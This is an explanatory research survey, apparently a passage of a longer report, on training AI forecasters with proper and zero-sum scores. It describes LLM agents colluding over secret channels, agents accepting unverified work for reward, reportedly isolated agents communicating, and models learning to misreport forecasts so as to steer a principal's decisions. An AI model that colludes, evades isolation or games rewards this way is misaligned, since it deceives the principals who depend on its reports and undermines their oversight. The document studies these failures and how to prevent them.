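Experiments have found language models colluding in games and in shared tasks, though not yet as forecasters under a zero-sum score. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, in which two players had adopted a secret channel. The pair exchanged 1,869 messages. About 12 per cent of these messages coordinated bluffs, and every game included some that did.

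Agents may behave differently if nobody invites them to collude. *Colosseum* (2026) distinguishes collusion by agents told to favor a coalition from collusion by agents given only the common goal. In its illustration, agents given only the common goal wrote mostly harmless messages, while those told to favor a coalition showed clearer signs of collusion. The paper also notes that agents may try to collude and fail, for instance because they coordinate badly.

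A principal can't safely assume that its advisors have no way to talk to each other. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

Cahyono studied what keeps collusion going. Two agents checked each other's work on short programs. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading a complete log, but the logs were too long for the channel between them, so the rules always required rejection. But the agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict on the work itself, so accepting usually earned them more points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. In earlier research with the same task, collusion had appeared in 94 per cent of runs across ten models.

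Cahyono saved 15 histories per model at the point where both agents had accepted twice and then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents still accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
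| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent with a new one didn't stop the other from accepting unverified work. With no reward, the remaining agent still did so in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts, while the new agent always refused. If the reward continued, the new agent usually learned to accept unverified work too. Even when the new agent was a different model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

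These agents couldn't follow the rule they were given and were rewarded for ignoring it, so some of what Cahyono calls collusion looks more like a shared bad habit than a conspiracy. The GPT-6-Luna pairs never made an explicit agreement. When Cahyono made the channel large enough for complete logs and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. A zero-sum score doesn't give advisors the same incentive, because lying together earns them no extra reward.

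Memory mattered in all three models, so the drug company could consult fresh copies for every decision. This would remove any record of past cooperation and the threats that depend on it. Using fresh copies wouldn't help if they had all acquired the same preference during training, because they could then tell the same lie without having dealt with each other.

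## What training does to the guarantees

The theorems on honest reporting apply to advisors that choose their reports to maximize expected reward, given what the others report. A trained model may not do this. Training only reinforces the higher-scoring outputs among those the developer samples, so if no sampled output comes close to a lie that would earn more reward, training can miss that lie. It can also leave a false forecast in place when correcting it would earn more reward.

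In Hudson's example of the intensive care unit, a forecaster that maximizes its expected score reports exactly a 70 per cent risk of death, the threshold for extra care. An ordinary model that the hospital keeps retraining on its latest patients behaves differently. While its forecast is below 70 per cent, nobody gets the extra care, nine patients in ten die, and retraining pushes the forecast up. Once the forecast passes 70 per cent, patients get the care, only one in five dies, and retraining pushes it down again. Hudson notes that the forecast keeps crossing the threshold.

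### How a model can learn to steer

Let *V*ₐ be the expected score of a model's forecast for action *a*, and *D*ₐ the probability that the principal takes that action after reading the report. A small change in the model's parameters changes its expected reward by

Σ *D*ₐ · (change in *V*ₐ) + Σ *V*ₐ · (change in *D*ₐ).

The first sum is the reward for better forecasts, and the second is the reward for steering the principal towards actions on which the model scores well. If the developer trains the model on records of past drug trials, the second sum is zero, because a new forecast can't change which drugs the company tested.

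Reinforcement learning on live decisions includes both sums without anyone having to calculate how the forecast affects the decision. Suppose the model's sampled reports sometimes underrate the better drug, A, which leads the company to test the more predictable drug, B. Under the ordinary Brier score, those reports get a higher average reward than honest ones, so training makes them more common.

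Hudson describes four ways in which a model might come to steer the decision even if its developer never deliberately lets a training update depend on the forecast's influence. The model might search over possible reports, either because the developer built it to or because it learned to, and give the one with the highest expected score. Such a model could find a lie that would raise its expected score, even if no update had ever rewarded that lie.

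Steering can also come from selection. In population-based training, a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps copying the ones that score best. Customers have a similar effect when they stay with the firm whose model has the best record. If one version happens to steer its users towards predictable choices, its record improves and it spreads, even if each version learned only from past data.

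A model might also learn the wrong rule from training. On past data, "report what you believe" and "report whatever will score best" lead to the same forecasts, so training can't favor one over the other. The two rules lead to different forecasts only when people start acting on the forecasts, and a model that can detect this may then start to misreport its beliefs.

Finally, developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates. A missing term in the gradient would then offer no protection.

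Hudson argues only that these routes are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. But they mean that a developer can't rule out steering just by training on historical data.

### Hudson's training experiments

Hudson tested the zero-sum score in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probability of each outcome. The simulated principal had random preferences and judged each action by the most favorable forecast for it. It then chose with a softmax rule, which gives every action some chance of being chosen and better-looking actions a higher chance.

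Hudson trained the models on the logarithmic score and deliberately passed the gradient through the principal's choice. Each update therefore reflected how a different forecast would have changed the decision, which put the reward for steering that decision directly into training.

The first experiment compared three kinds of training:

- With no intervention, the model received its ordinary score.
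- With an identical opponent, it received its score minus that of an exact copy. The update treated the copy's forecasts as fixed numbers.
- With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, one model produced two slightly different forecasts. Each forecast was then updated against the other, held fixed.

With no intervention, the model became the most accurate of the three on the actions the principal chose, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving at about the same time. Under both zero-sum versions, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's utility kept rising. The differences from training with no intervention were statistically significant.

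According to Hudson, steering reinforces itself. The less accurate the model's forecast for an action, the more the model gains by making sure the principal avoids it. Training also discourages any correction that would make the principal more likely to choose that action.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried three ways of training them to stop. One kept the ordinary score but removed the gradient through the principal's choice, which is like training on past data. The other two were the zero-sum versions.

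The identical opponent worked about as well as removing the gradient. Against an identical copy, the model's zero-sum score is zero for every action, so every *V*ₐ in the second sum of the formula above is zero and the reward for steering disappears. The first sum remains because the copy's forecasts stay fixed while the model improves its own.

Dropout eliminated steering faster and more completely than removing the gradient did, and gave the principal higher utility, but its advantage over the identical opponent was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate forecaster gains if the principal chooses the action they disagree about, which exposes the worse forecast to correction. The same incentive can lead a better-informed advisor to mislead a principal, but it seems to have helped in this experiment, perhaps because the differences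 were small and random.

The results barely changed when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more advisors or first trained the models on historical data. They also held when the principal chose only among actions with above-median expected utility.

These experiments show that the zero-sum score can work with gradient updates as well as in equilibrium. But Hudson calls the environment a toy and wants tests in more complex ones, especially with real data. The principal followed a smooth, known formula, so the way to influence it could be calculated exactly for each update. A real company might respond unpredictably, or change its mind only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Hudson also built the reward for steering into the updates, so the experiments don't show whether a language model would learn to steer without that help. A model trained not to steer a simulated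 principal might still steer a real one.

### Options that nobody tests

If the company never tests a drug, no outcome corrects the forecast for it. In the theory, this leaves advisors indifferent about what they say. In training, the forecast can drift as the developer updates the same parameters on other questions, and what the model learns from other drugs may make the forecast better or worse.

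The errors that survive tend to be underestimates. If the model rates an untested drug too highly, the company tests it and the model learns from the result. The company doesn't test a drug that the model rates too low, so no result corrects the error.

Training can even get stuck at reports that Hudson's theorem rules out. Suppose drug A has a 0.5 chance of success and drug B has a 0.6 chance, but two copies of a model both forecast 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. This is not an equilibrium, because one copy could report 0.6 for B, get it tested and win 0.04 on average. But a copy that raises its forecast for B only to 0.42 or 0.45 gains nothing, because the company still tests A. If the sampled forecasts for B never go above 0.5, the rewards won't move them.

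This matters most when a developer uses forecasts to train another system. Hudson imagines a model that proposes actions and learns from their predicted outcomes, because the developer can carry out only one action at a time. If the forecasts for untested actions are wrong, that model learns to misjudge those actions. A lottery among the more promising actions would give the forecaster some feedback, but slowly.

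When the developer knows the right answer for every option, as with artificial examples, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends applying a proper score directly, which avoids the noise of sampling. It recommends reinforcement learning when the developer sees only the result of the action taken.

### Copies that always tie

Using two copies of one model satisfies the assumption that advisors have the same beliefs. But if both copies always give the same forecast, their zero-sum scores are zero whatever the model's parameters are, so a developer who updates both sides of the comparison together gets no gradient.

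Hudson's two methods avoid this. One holds the opponent fixed during each update, so the trained copy can still gain from being accurate. The other uses dropout to make the forecasts differ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, random sampling can also make them differ.

The developer has to keep replacing the fixed opponent with the latest version of the model, because an old version is a less-informed rival. The newer model then again has a reason to steer towards the drug that its rival misjudges most.

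### Subtracting a group average

A popular training method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), looks a lot like the zero-sum score. The model answers the same question several times. The developer scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely.

If all the answers lead to one decision and the developer scores them on the same outcome, subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score gives that answer's zero-sum score multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers in the group. A related method, RLOO, subtracts the average score of only the other answers, which gives the zero-sum score exactly.

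The resemblance no longer holds if each answer leads to its own decision, as in a simulator that runs once per answer. For example, a group might contain eight reports on drugs A and B, whose true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. Four are honest, and the other four falsely give A a chance of 0.2.

| Arrangement | Drug tested | Expected score of honest reports | Expected score of false reports | After subtracting the average: honest | After subtracting the average: false |
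|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per report | A after honest reports, B after false ones | −0.250 | −0.188 | −0.031 | +0.031 |
| One shared decision, optimistic rule | A | −0.250 | −0.340 | +0.045 | −0.045 |

When each report leads to its own decision, training reinforces lies that steer the decision. Subtracting the other reports' scores makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change the incentives, because those scores don't depend on this report. When the reports share one decision, a report that changes which drug the company tests changes every report's score, so the subtraction cancels the gain from steering.

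### Dividing by the standard deviation

The other step in GRPO causes trouble even when forecasts don't affect any decision. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out the forecast that the update aims for. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation is like replacing the true probability of each outcome with

(true probability of the outcome) / (standard deviation of the group's scores if it occurs),

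and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance and the model's sampled forecasts cluster closely around 0.7. Under the Brier score, the spread of the scores is about 0.6 times the spread of the forecasts if the event happens, and 1.4 times if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the penalty for a failed forecast relative to the reward for a successful one. The update therefore pushes the forecasts towards 0.845 instead of 0.7. Once they reach 0.845, the target rises to about 0.93, and it keeps rising towards 1. The logarithmic score gives the same targets.

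In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this runaway process in a very simple model. It had to learn the chance of an event in each of 20 categories by choosing among 99 possible forecasts. GRPO drove the forecast to 0.99 in every category where the true chance was above one half, and to 0.01 in every category where it was below. The average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies, called the *calibration error*, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Accuracy was 75 per cent either way, so a developer who checked only whether the model favored the right outcome would have missed the problem.

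They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

This would hurt a company choosing among drugs even if its advisors were honest. If the model gives 0.99 to every drug with a better than even chance of success, the company can't tell a drug with a 0.6 chance from one with a 0.9 chance. The rewards within each group still add up to zero, so checking that sum wouldn't reveal the fault.

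Forecasters trained on real events show the effect too. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that 39.3 per cent of a model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent after standard GRPO, compared with 7.9 per cent after training without the division. But the model trained without the division sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text. Ye and colleagues show that when there are more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes, although in their experiments it mainly caused overconfidence.

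### Clipped scores and attitudes to risk

The logarithmic score can be minus infinity, so developers often limit it. A common method scores any probability below some floor as if it were the floor when that outcome occurs. Ye and colleagues prove that this makes the score improper, because a model can then report zero for a very unlikely event without receiving the full penalty.

With their floor of 0.001, a model gains by lying only about events with a chance below about 0.0027, and the gain is tiny. A higher floor can do real harm. Suppose the drug company rejects any drug with more than a 1 per cent risk of a fatal side effect, and the floor is 0.01. A model that estimates the risk at 2 per cent has an expected score of −0.098 if it reports that figure and −0.092 if it reports zero. It therefore scores best by leaving out a risk that would lead the company to reject the drug.

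*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the forecast itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. For a yes-or-no question, nothing then has a higher expected score than an honest report, but the model has no reason to distinguish a chance of 0.001 from a smaller one. The Brier score does not need this limit.

The theorems also assume risk-neutral advisors. Training updates that follow the average reward fit this assumption, but common additions to training don't. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes how much each outcome counts. Many developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its original version. Turtel and colleagues leave out this penalty because it makes the model trade off accuracy against staying close to its old behavior. Keeping only the highest-scoring of several trained models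 can favor one that gambled and got lucky, as in a winner-take-all contest. A model that has learned to search for good reports could have any attitude to risk.

### Language models trained on proper scores

Training on proper scores improves language models' forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on past questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and on automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier penalty of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market did better than all three, with a penalty of 0.151.

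Turtel and colleagues trained a separate version of GPT-OSS-120B with each of five strictly proper scores, using 7,076 questions about news events, and tested the versions on 965 others. Two of the scores belong to the "beta" family. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts more weight on errors near one half.

| Score used as the reward | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Average length of answer, in tokens |
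|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five scores have the same best report, but the trained models differ, especially in calibration. A proper score determines which forecast is best, but it doesn't determine how close limited training gets to that forecast. Most of these results come from one training run per score. When the researchers repeated the runs for the logarithmic and Brier scores, the small differences in overall performance depended on the run.

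Newer systems also learn to look for evidence. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search news archives and forecast the same event on several dates. The model's Brier penalty, on the scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out why, they gave the articles it had found to other models. Better articles lowered the penalty by 0.011 to 0.016, while better use of the same articles lowered it by about 0.06. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller search agent on resolved Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, while its searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

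None of this work let a forecast affect a principal's decision. Most of it used events that had already happened. Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that outcomes don't depend on the forecaster, and in Turtel and colleagues' study the system that determined the outcomes never received the forecasts. The experiments with WALLA pooled several models' forecasts but didn't train the models that made them.

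*Beyond Binary Rewards* comes closest to the decision problem, because the model chooses an answer and then forecasts whether that answer is correct. With the Brier score alone, the model could score well by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and saying so. The reward prevents this by adding 1 to the Brier score when the answer is correct, so the model does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. The same bonus for success aligns a single advisor with a principal.

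The logarithmic score would not work with the same bonus. An answer with an even chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. The model would earn more by giving the wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being correct.

With the Brier version, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 62.1 per cent of questions correctly on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Ordinary training on correctness gave 63.0 per cent, but its calibration error was 0.37, compared with 0.03 for the Brier version. The bonus works because the developer knows it wants correct answers, whereas a principal choosing between drugs may have no such simple measure.

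*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models on events that haven't happened yet. Every evening, its system collects questions that will be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The models search the web and make forecasts, and the system updates them once the outcomes are known. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. Nobody acted on the forecasts, so they couldn't affect the outcomes. If a drug company used the same daily loop to choose which drugs to test, and scored each model only on its forecasts for those drugs, the updates would start to reward models for steering the company's choice.
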